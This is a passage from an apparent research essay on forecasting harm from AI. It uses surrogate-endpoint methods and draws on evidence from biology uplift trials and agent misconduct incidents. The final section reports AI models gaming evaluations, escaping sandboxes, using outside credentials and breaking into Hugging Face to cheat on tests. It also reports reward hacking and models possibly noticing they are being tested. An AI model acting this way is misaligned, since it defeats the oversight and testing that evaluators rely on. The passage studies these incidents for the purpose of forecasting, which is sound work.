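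A surrogate can meet these conditions for one set of treatments and not for another. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it would be a poor one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a test of exploit-writing might work for comparing two AI models but be useless for comparing two software repair policies, which change the number of successful intrusions without changing what any model can do.

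Even choosing a threshold can be hard. Prentice discusses using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that, among women inside it, those who were screened die at the same rate as those who weren't. Meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other. Using "serious intrusion" as a surrogate for financial damage would raise the same problem, since a broad definition includes many break-ins that cost almost nothing and a narrow one misses some whose losses add up.

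Prentice suggested checking the first condition by fitting a model with both the surrogate and the treatment, and testing whether the treatment's coefficients are zero. He added that data alone wouldn't normally be enough and that researchers would also need to understand the biology. He was fairly pessimistic about finding measures that qualify. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but deaths from heart disease didn't fall as expected.

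### The surrogate paradox

A forecast based on a surrogate can get the direction of an effect wrong, as well as its size. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also save lives, in patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug.

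Over an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients who received one of the two drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs should have prevented, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped both drugs but couldn't identify the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Restated for harm from AI, they are:

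- At any given level of general capability, models with a higher indicator are linked to more harm.
- More capable models tend to have a higher indicator.
- Among models with the same indicator, the more capable ones are linked to at least as much harm.

If all three conditions hold, moving to a more capable model raises the indicator, which raises harm, and nothing else about the model lowers harm. The last condition is weaker than full mediation, which would require more capable models to be linked to exactly the same harm as less capable models with the same indicator value. A forecaster who only needs the direction of a change can therefore leave out a causal path, as long as that path doesn't lower harm.

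In CAST, patients taking the drugs probably faced a higher risk than patients with equally few extra heartbeats who weren't taking them, which violates the medical equivalent of the last condition. With AI, safeguards are the most likely reason for the condition to fail. If a developer releases a model that writes better exploits but is much harder for criminals to use, the indicator will rise even though damage may fall.

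An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds how many individuals a treatment could be harming despite a favourable surrogate. Similarly, the average success rate of intrusions could fall across all companies but rise for hospitals.

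### Mediation within one release and prediction across many

A forecaster may have good evidence that a mediator carries the whole effect and still be unable to predict harm from it. Schultzberg (2026) proved this in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a study of when companies can judge a change to an AI product from test results, without an experiment on users. His Proposition 1 distinguishes Prentice's conditions, which apply to the users within one experiment, from trial-level surrogacy, which means that across many experiments a change's effect on the test predicts its effect on the outcome.

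To show that Prentice's conditions can hold without trial-level surrogacy, Schultzberg constructed a set of changes that fall into four equally likely kinds.

| Effect on the test | Effect on the outcome per unit of the test | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In every row, the change affects the outcome only through what the test measures, so mediation is complete. But the test result doesn't predict whether a change will help or hurt the outcome, because a change that adds 1 to the test result is equally likely to do either, and so is a change that adds 2.

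In the reverse construction, which is simpler, each change affects the test and the outcome by the same amount but through separate routes, with independent noise in each. The effect on the test then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, but Prentice's conditions fail because people with the same test result still have different outcomes depending on whether they received the change.

The proposition also applies to forecasts of harm if the "change" is a new AI model. Even if a study established that one model increased intrusions entirely by writing better exploits, the next model might improve mostly at exploiting obscure software, so that each extra point on a test of exploit writing would add much less harm. Conversely, a general capability score can predict harm well without being a mediator, provided that the score and the harm keep changing together as new models arrive.

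Regulators of medicines already treat the two properties separately. The review *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes one measure of how closely a surrogate and an outcome agree among patients and another of how closely the treatment effects on them agree across trials. According to British guidance it quotes, agreement among patients isn't enough to justify relying on a surrogate. A forecaster of harm from AI would similarly need a record of how much the indicator and the harm changed after each of several model releases.

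The releases in that record also have to be of the same kind. In an example from Schultzberg, one class of changes has an average effect of −3 on both the test and the outcome, and another class has an average effect of +3 on both. Within each class, the effect on the test explains none of the variation in the effect on the outcome. When an analyst pools the two classes, the effect on the test appears to explain 81% of that variation. He describes comparisons across AI systems with very different capabilities as the extreme case of this mistake. Data that span many years of AI models carry this risk.

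### When the link changes

The link between a mediator and a harm can also weaken after people begin to rely on it. If developers withhold models that score high on a hacking test, forecasters can't observe how much harm those models would have caused, so they can no longer check the link at high scores, where it matters most. Schultzberg simulated a similar problem in which a company launched changes with good test results and ran experiments only on the doubtful ones. When large gains on the test stopped helping users, 31% of launches failed to improve the outcome, although the company's rule was supposed to keep that share below 10%. Monitoring the experiments on doubtful changes detected the break in the link in 1.7% of simulated runs, while adding experiments on a random 40% of launches detected it in 96%.

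To test a forecast, a developer could randomize something small, such as which accounts get stricter monitoring, and count the attempts at misuse in each group. Nobody would randomize the release of a dangerous model for this purpose.

### Proximate determinants of fertility

In demography, full mediation holds almost by definition. Income and education can change how many children people have only by changing behaviour or biology, for example through the use of contraception. Bongaarts (2015), in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*, restates a model from the 1970s that multiplies these direct causes together:

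TFR = C_m × C_c × C_i × C_a × TF

TFR is the number of children per woman. TF, usually about 15, is the number women would have if nothing reduced births. Each C is an index between 0 and 1 for one factor that reduces them: time outside marriage or cohabitation, contraception, the infertile period after a birth, and abortion. With a TF of 15 and invented index values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, TFR is about 3.3. Bongaarts argues that, with accurate measurement and modelling, the proximate determinants should account for all the variation in fertility.

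Even this model had to be revised. It assumed that only women in a marriage or stable union have children, so it left out a path to births that later became more common. It counted some women twice because they used contraception while still infertile after a birth. It compared behaviour at the time of a survey with births from the previous three years, although the behaviour relevant to those births had taken place, on average, 27 months before the survey. Data on abortion were often poor or missing. Bongaarts's revised model fits surveys from 36 developing countries better than the earlier versions do.

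He decided against adding an index for sterility because it no longer varies much between countries. In Cameroon, the share of women in their forties who were childless fell from 9.9% in 1991, mostly reflecting sterility in earlier decades, to 2.4% in 2011. Leaving out a cause is harmless only while it doesn't vary, and a cause can start to vary, as the supply of free web addresses did for phishing.

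The formula that breaks damaging intrusions into attempts, success rate and damage is complete in the same way, because it is true by arithmetic. General capability can't change the total without changing one of these factors, so someone who could measure all three accurately would not need a general score to explain past intrusions. In practice, forecasters replace the success rate with a benchmark score and the number of attempts with a guess, and the formula is not guaranteed to hold for these substitutes.

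### Fundamental causes of disease

Sociologists of health have argued for paying more attention to distal causes, those further removed from the disease. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, Link and Phelan (1995) objected that epidemiologists focused on causes close to the disease, such as diet and cholesterol, and treated social conditions as only a starting point. They noted that low socioeconomic status goes with higher mortality in all 14 major categories of causes of death, a pattern that no single mechanism could explain.

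Their theory is that status provides resources people can use in many ways. *Social conditions as fundamental causes of health inequalities* (2010) lists these as money, knowledge, prestige, power and useful social connections. When medicine removes one mechanism that links poverty to illness, people with more resources are better placed to benefit from the next advance, and the association returns through a new mechanism. A study that correctly identified every mechanism at one time could therefore find that they explained the whole association, yet still predict poorly what would happen thirty years later.

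General capability might work in a similar way, since the same model can write an email, clone a voice or search through stolen files. As an invented example, suppose that the harm from scams is

harm = (weight of emails × email skill) + (weight of voices × voice skill)

At first both skills are 10, emails have a weight of 5 and voices a weight of 0, so the harm is 50. Five years later general capability has doubled and both skills are 20. Better filters have cut the weight of emails to 1, but scammers have switched to cloned voices, which now have a weight of 4. The harm is 20 + 80 = 100. A forecaster who assumed that harm rises in proportion to general capability would have predicted 100, while one who tracked only emails and foresaw the filters would have predicted 20.

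The example assumes that scammers replace everything they lose to the filters. If they replace only half, voices have a weight of 2 and the harm is 60, so both forecasts miss by 40. How useful a general score is over long periods therefore depends largely on how easily people can switch methods, and this surely differs between harms.

The theory of fundamental causes also implies that resources matter less for diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. *When Did the Health Gradient Emerge?*, a study of mortality in southern Sweden, describes earlier work on Providence, Rhode Island, in 1865. People too poor to pay taxes died more often than taxpayers from tuberculosis, heart disease and respiratory diseases, but about as often from contagious diseases (a category that evidently left out tuberculosis). That fits the theory to some extent, as even the rich had few defences against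 many infections at the time. Likewise, general AI capability should have a weaker link to harms that depend on something AI can't provide, such as enriched uranium.

Bongaarts's account is compatible with Link and Phelan's. At any moment, some set of proximate variables carries the whole effect, but the set changes over the years. This favours specific indicators for forecasts of the next few months, when the methods of attack will be mostly the same. For forecasts several years ahead, a general score is more likely to reflect methods that nobody has used yet.

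### Adding the general score to the model

Prentice proposed the basic check. The forecaster fits a model that predicts harm from the specific indicators, then adds the general score and sees whether the predictions improve. The comparison should use later data that wasn't used to fit either model, because an extra variable always improves the fit to old data at least slightly. Plotting the first model's errors against the general score can also reveal a remaining association that isn't linear.

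If the general score and harm both trend upward, the score can seem to improve the forecast beyond what the measured causes provide, even when it doesn't. Using changes from one period to the next instead of levels removes much of this problem but makes measurement noise matter more.

Lack of data is harder to overcome. In the noise example above, the correlation between X and Y that remains after allowing for W is 0.35. With ten yearly observations, a remaining correlation has to be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant. A study would need roughly 60 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35. No kind of harm from today's AI has 60 years of records. Monthly data provide more points, but neighbouring months aren't independent, and data from many countries or industries raise Schultzberg's problem of pooling unlike cases.

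Forecasters may therefore learn very little from a finding of zero. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug, to estimate how much of its effect on cognitive decline came through amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The estimates were close to zero, as expected for a drug that hadn't shown a benefit, but the width of the confidence intervals varied by up to a factor of 17 between reasonable methods of analysis. Depending on the method, an analyst could have ruled out all but a tiny effect or hardly anything from the same data. Forecasters should choose their measures before they look at the results, and report the interval as well as the estimate.

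The table lists the main explanations for each result.

| Result | Possible explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| X still predicts harm | AI contributes by a path that isn't on the list | Read reports of real cases for uses that no indicator covers |
| X still predicts harm | The indicators are noisy | Repeat the measurements and average them |
| X still predicts harm | X and the harm share a trend over time | Use changes in place of levels |
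| X still predicts harm | Something else affects both the indicators and the harm | Measure it and add it to the model |
| X still predicts harm | The model has the wrong curve for M | Try other shapes |
| X adds nothing | Full mediation holds | Test again on a later period |
| X adds nothing | There are too few data, or X and M move too closely together | Check how large an effect the interval allows |
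| X adds nothing | X is itself noisy | Try another general score |
| X adds nothing | A direct effect and a common cause cancel out | Look for an experiment, or a sudden change in one of them |
| X adds nothing | A new path hasn't opened yet | Watch for new methods of attack |

If the forecaster knows the reliability of the indicator, it's possible to work out whether noise could be the whole explanation. Under full mediation with random error in W,

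corr(X, Y) = corr(X, W) × corr(W, Y) / r

In the noise example, the two correlations with the indicator are 0.753 and 0.586, and dividing their product by 0.7 gives 0.63. If the measured correlation between general capability and harm were 0.75, noise in the indicator would not fully explain it, and the forecaster should look for a missing path or a common cause.

Another test is to measure the indicator a second time and average the two results. If the measurements are independent and each has a reliability of 0.7, the average has a reliability of 0.82. If noise in the indicator is the only reason the general score carries weight, that weight should then fall from 0.44 to about 0.33. If it stays at 0.44 in a large enough sample, something other than noise is contributing to it.

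## Checking a specific indicator against the harm in biology

A specific indicator can cover the right domain and contain little noise, but still measure something far removed from the harm. In biology, for example, researchers have measured AI's help at several distances from an actual attack. The table lists their measures from the furthest to the closest.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What it leaves out |
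|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether a model can recall and explain published facts | Applying the facts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Whether a model can work out why an experiment failed | Whether a person could act on the answer |
| Written-plan trials | How good a plan people write with and without AI | Carrying out the plan |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete hands-on tasks with and without AI | Obtaining materials, combining the tasks and causing harm |
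| Attacks | The harm itself | Nothing, but there are too few to count |

### Test scores across model generations

Forecasters can no longer learn much from knowledge questions. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5 had saturated a widely used set of long-form questions about biological threats by August 2025. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to a range of biology benchmarks and found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks.

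The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. It has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next, and virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Anterola and colleagues collected VCT scores for successive models and results from Anthropic's trials of how much its models improved the protocols people wrote.

| Model | Release | VCT score | Anthropic's uplift trial |
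|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | about 30% | Not an Anthropic model |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 35% | 1.82 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 41% | Not an Anthropic model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 52% | Not an Anthropic model |

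The VCT scores in the table rise fairly steadily, but other sources give different scores for the same models. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Opus 4.5 at 48%, and *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests, lists Opus 4.6 at 48.3%. A forecaster who mixed sources could find that the score fell by 6 points between these two models or that it rose by 10. The best model in the test's original 2025 study had already scored 43.8%, which is higher than the table's score for GPT-5.

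Comparisons within one source are safer. In *RSP Evaluations*, the score rises from 48.3% for Opus 4.6 to 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models in May 2026, about the level of teams of top virologists.

Not all of the newest models continue the rise. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of whether a model could help novices, and slightly better on tests for more advanced threats. Thezvi suspects that the model may have noticed it was being tested.

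A general capability score can be a good guide to virology skill but a poor guide to skill at combining exploits, even for the same two models. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the general capability index, and Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, scored 161. Opus 5 was marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology but clearly worse at combining exploits, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on hacking.

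### Trials with written plans

Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which 100 people planned with or without GPT-4. The model gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A RAND exercise likewise found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

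Uplift on tasks done entirely at a computer now looks much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. (Those percentages give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published ratio probably includes a statistical adjustment.)

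The models alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, which is above the virologists' average but far below the best models' scores. Users evidently don't get the full benefit of a model's capability, and a benchmark that tests only the model can't measure this loss.

Anthropic's figures of 1.82 and 1.97 were just below 2, the level the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic published no confidence intervals, but they don't give the sample sizes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes another Anthropic trial, on plans for acquiring a weapon, which had 8 to 10 people in each group.

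If each group in the protocol trials had nine people, and their scores had a standard deviation of 40% of the group's average, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.9. A trial of that size couldn't distinguish 1.82 from 1.97, or either from 2.

The dip with Opus 4.6 could therefore be noise. Anterola and colleagues add that a model might do worse because it recognises the trial as a test. *RSP Evaluations* reports an average of 5.6 critical failures per protocol with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol, even with Mythos Preview. The VCT score in the table above rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the protocols got worse.

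Anthropic has since moved on to harder exercises with experts. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It also thinks that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

In November 2026, teams had 16 hours to work on demanding research problems with Mythos 5.2. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the graders' estimate that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A forecaster who tracked only time saved would see uplift nearly double and miss that graders still consider the plans unlikely to work.

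The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with another model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. That is the right comparison for deciding whether releasing Beam adds risk, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much risk AI adds in total. The trial was also small, and its result wasn't statistically significant.

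### A laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, has run the largest trial of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

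The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

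The interval is wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Measures of partial progress are more favorable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they fitted a model that pools all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI probably helped somewhat, but a fourfold gain like the one Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks looks unlikely in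 the laboratory.

### Whether test scores would have predicted the result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results before they were known. The group had 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Completion without AI | Completion with AI |
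|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 95% interval for 4 successes among 77 people is about 1% to 13%. The median forecast of 27% is far above it, so the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people with AI would finish. Dividing 27% by 12% gives a relative uplift of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for the ratio, so they were not clearly wrong about relative uplift.

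Forecasters who relied only on the VCT would probably have been wrong in the same direction. In early 2025 the best model answered about twice as many questions correctly as virologists did, which suggests that novices with access to it should do rather well. Forecasters also could not calibrate the score, because earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work had been small or short. They would have had the same problem with a general capability score. Active Site's trial provides only one imprecise point on the curve relating either score to laboratory success.

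Part of the gap between results on the VCT and in the laboratory comes from how novices use AI. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because hands-on technique is easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task. In a METR post (2026), one of the trial's senior authors adds that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models find mistakes.

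The models' own mistakes seem to have mattered at least as much for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing suitable materials, of whom 12 completed the task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 in 29) instead of 21% (12 in 56).

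Much of the failure therefore came at a step people did on a computer, where one would expect AI to be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If so, a repeat of the trial could show more uplift without any improvement in manual skills. But the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory, so correct advice wouldn't necessarily bring everyone else up to 41%.

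### From the laboratory to an attack

Even a novice who completed every task in the trial would have been far from causing an outbreak. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and it tested the tasks separately. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement. No accepted test measures AI's effect on formulation or delivery.

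As in a cyberattack, the probabilities of the stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the stages that depend on information succeed 90% of the time and the physical ones 2%. The whole attack then works 1.8% of the time. Perfect information would raise this only to 2%, and a test of knowledge would measure the improvement in information but not its small effect on the attack's chance of success.

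The physical stages may hinder an attacker less than this suggests, because there are sometimes several ways to achieve the same result. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn that treating acquisition or delivery as a single step understates the risk.

Nobody can check an indicator of biological harm from AI against a record of attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in early 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, and that successful biological attacks of any kind are extremely rare. In October, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a biological weapons project. Anterola and colleagues assigned values to attempts and damage for cybercrime but not for biology, where they concluded that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical safety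 threshold.

### Differences between kinds of weapon

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters can measure uplift for one kind of weapon and apply the result to others. Their study for Amazon had 527 participants, each working on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day, another wrote a plan without AI, and a third used AI from the start. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

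Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one score improved by a statistically significant amount, equal to 10% or more of its range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. In at least one domain, AI significantly raised scores for one type of plan and significantly lowered them for the other.

The study also casts doubt on expert-quality advice as an indicator. Experts judged the model's instructions to be at expert level in 69% of chemical plans and 68% of radiological plans, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The shares were 26% for nuclear plans and 19% for biological plans.

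Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone can't predict how uplift varies between domains. Their main experiment doesn't test this, because they studied only one model and didn't compare its uplift with any benchmark scores. A single general score could still predict four different levels of uplift if each domain had its own curve relating score to uplift. Researchers would have to repeat the study with several models of different general capability to find out. The domains may also differ less than the verdicts suggest, since a result just below a threshold counts as no uplift.

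The follow-up by Gupta and colleagues is better evidence for the claim. Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of requests behind the radiological result and updated its content filter. When the researchers tested it again, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. They don't report general scores from before and after, but the changes probably affected them very little. If so, the model's general score was about the same when it provided material uplift and when it no longer did.

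### Automation and the physical barriers

Test scores may come to predict laboratory success better than they do now. If a robot can do the manual work, carrying out a model's correct instructions no longer requires a skilled person. In the invented example above, raising the success rate of the physical stages from 2% to 20% would increase the whole attack's chance of success tenfold, to 18%, without any change in the model's knowledge.

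Laboratories have already automated some of this work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. One model wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

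These are legitimate projects with expensive equipment, and a lone attacker would still need access to such a laboratory without its owners noticing. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers had experimentally validated a new human pathogen designed by AI. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless regard the physical barriers as temporary, and recommend monitoring automated laboratories and access to DNA synthesis. A forecaster should track both separately from the VCT, because they could change how much each extra point on the test matters.

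Repeating the laboratory trial would measure the link directly. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, because four new frontier models came out while the first was running. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark.

Future trials may need to be much larger or measure something other than full completion. After learning the first result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 6.6% still succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference forecast for 2030. Recording how far each person gets through the smaller steps would reveal a change sooner.

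## Forecasting misconduct by AI agents

To forecast whether an AI agent will do something its operators have forbidden, a forecaster has to predict what the agent will do as well as what it can do. In a biological attack, by contrast, a person decides to do harm, and AI may or may not help.

### Ability, propensity, opportunity and safeguards

The number of harmful events depends on how much work agents do and on four other factors:

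harmful events = tasks × opportunity × propensity × ability × share that safeguards miss

Opportunity is the share of tasks in which the agent could reach something off limits, such as another company's server. Propensity is the share of those tasks in which it tries to reach it. Ability is the share of attempts that would succeed if nobody intervened. Safeguards such as monitoring stop some of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

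In this invented example, a company replaces an older model with a more capable one.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Opportunity | 2% | 2% |
| Propensity | 10% | 1% |
| Ability | 20% | 60% |
| Share that safeguards miss | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful events per year | 200 | 60 |

Ability triples, but harmful events fall by 70% because propensity falls tenfold.

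Models' ability to break into systems also can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 60% to 100% would multiply the harm by only 1.7, while propensity could still rise or fall by a factor of ten or more. As models get better at breaking in, more of the difference in harm between them must come from the other factors.

General capability can affect those factors too. A more capable model may find more ways around a restriction, which raises opportunity. It may also be able to finish more tasks honestly, which gives it less reason to get around one. Greater capability could therefore raise or lower the harm rate, and a forecaster has to estimate the direction from data on conduct.

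### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The break-in involved at least three previously unknown security flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to do this was no surprise. In several independent benchmarks, frontier models had already found flaws in real software and combined them to take over realistic networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, had also scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

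That argument appeared a day after the disclosure, so it has the benefit of hindsight, but the benchmark results it relies on are older. Epoch AI treats the models' choice to attack as a separate matter. The benchmarks provided little evidence about that choice, because testing whether a model can break into a network when told to doesn't measure how often it would do so unasked.

Some earlier work did point towards this kind of conduct. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The researchers varied model size, training time and other resources, and found that more powerful agents often scored higher while doing worse at what the designers wanted. They expected the problem to grow unless developers took countermeasures.

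AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a closer precedent. AISI had accidentally made one of its hacking tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and used a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. A forecaster who knew of this case and the benchmark results had good reason to expect that some model would eventually break into a real system to cheat on a test. But none of these sources estimated how likely that was or how often it would happen.

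Records of past tests allow a rough estimate of how often incidents occur. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. With only three events, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. At the estimated rate, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would have a 19% chance of at least one incident.

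The estimated rate depends heavily on the denominator. The scan had missed some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Dividing the same four incidents by 481 million would give about 1 in 120 million, but that total probably includes a great many tasks in which the model had no opportunity to do harm.

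Operators can also change opportunity and safeguards quickly without changing the model. AISI reported in August that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests. These changes should reduce the number of incidents per test even if every model behaves as before. A forecast based on capability or propensity alone would miss this improvement.

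### Sandbox tests of successive Claude models

Anthropic's own tests provide the clearest case of capability and misconduct moving in opposite directions. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from everything outside it. The tests included more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

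| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is the most capable of these models. According to thezvi, its gain over Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's version of the general capability index is almost enough to double the chance of success on a given task. In a test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%.

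General capability alone does not predict these misconduct rates well. A forecaster who assumed that misconduct rises with capability would have predicted a rate above 39% for Mythos 5.2, at least 12 times the actual rate. If misconduct simply fell as capability rose, Opus 5.5 should have a clearly higher rate than the substantially more capable Mythos 5.2, but the two rates differ by about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance.

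Extrapolating the sandbox rate itself would have correctly forecast a further fall for Mythos 5.2, but the size of the forecast fall depends on the method. The rate nearly halved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Another fall in the same proportion gives 11% for Mythos 5.2, more than three times the actual rate. A straight line through the first two rates gives 3%, which is almost exactly right, but extending the line to the next model gives a negative rate.

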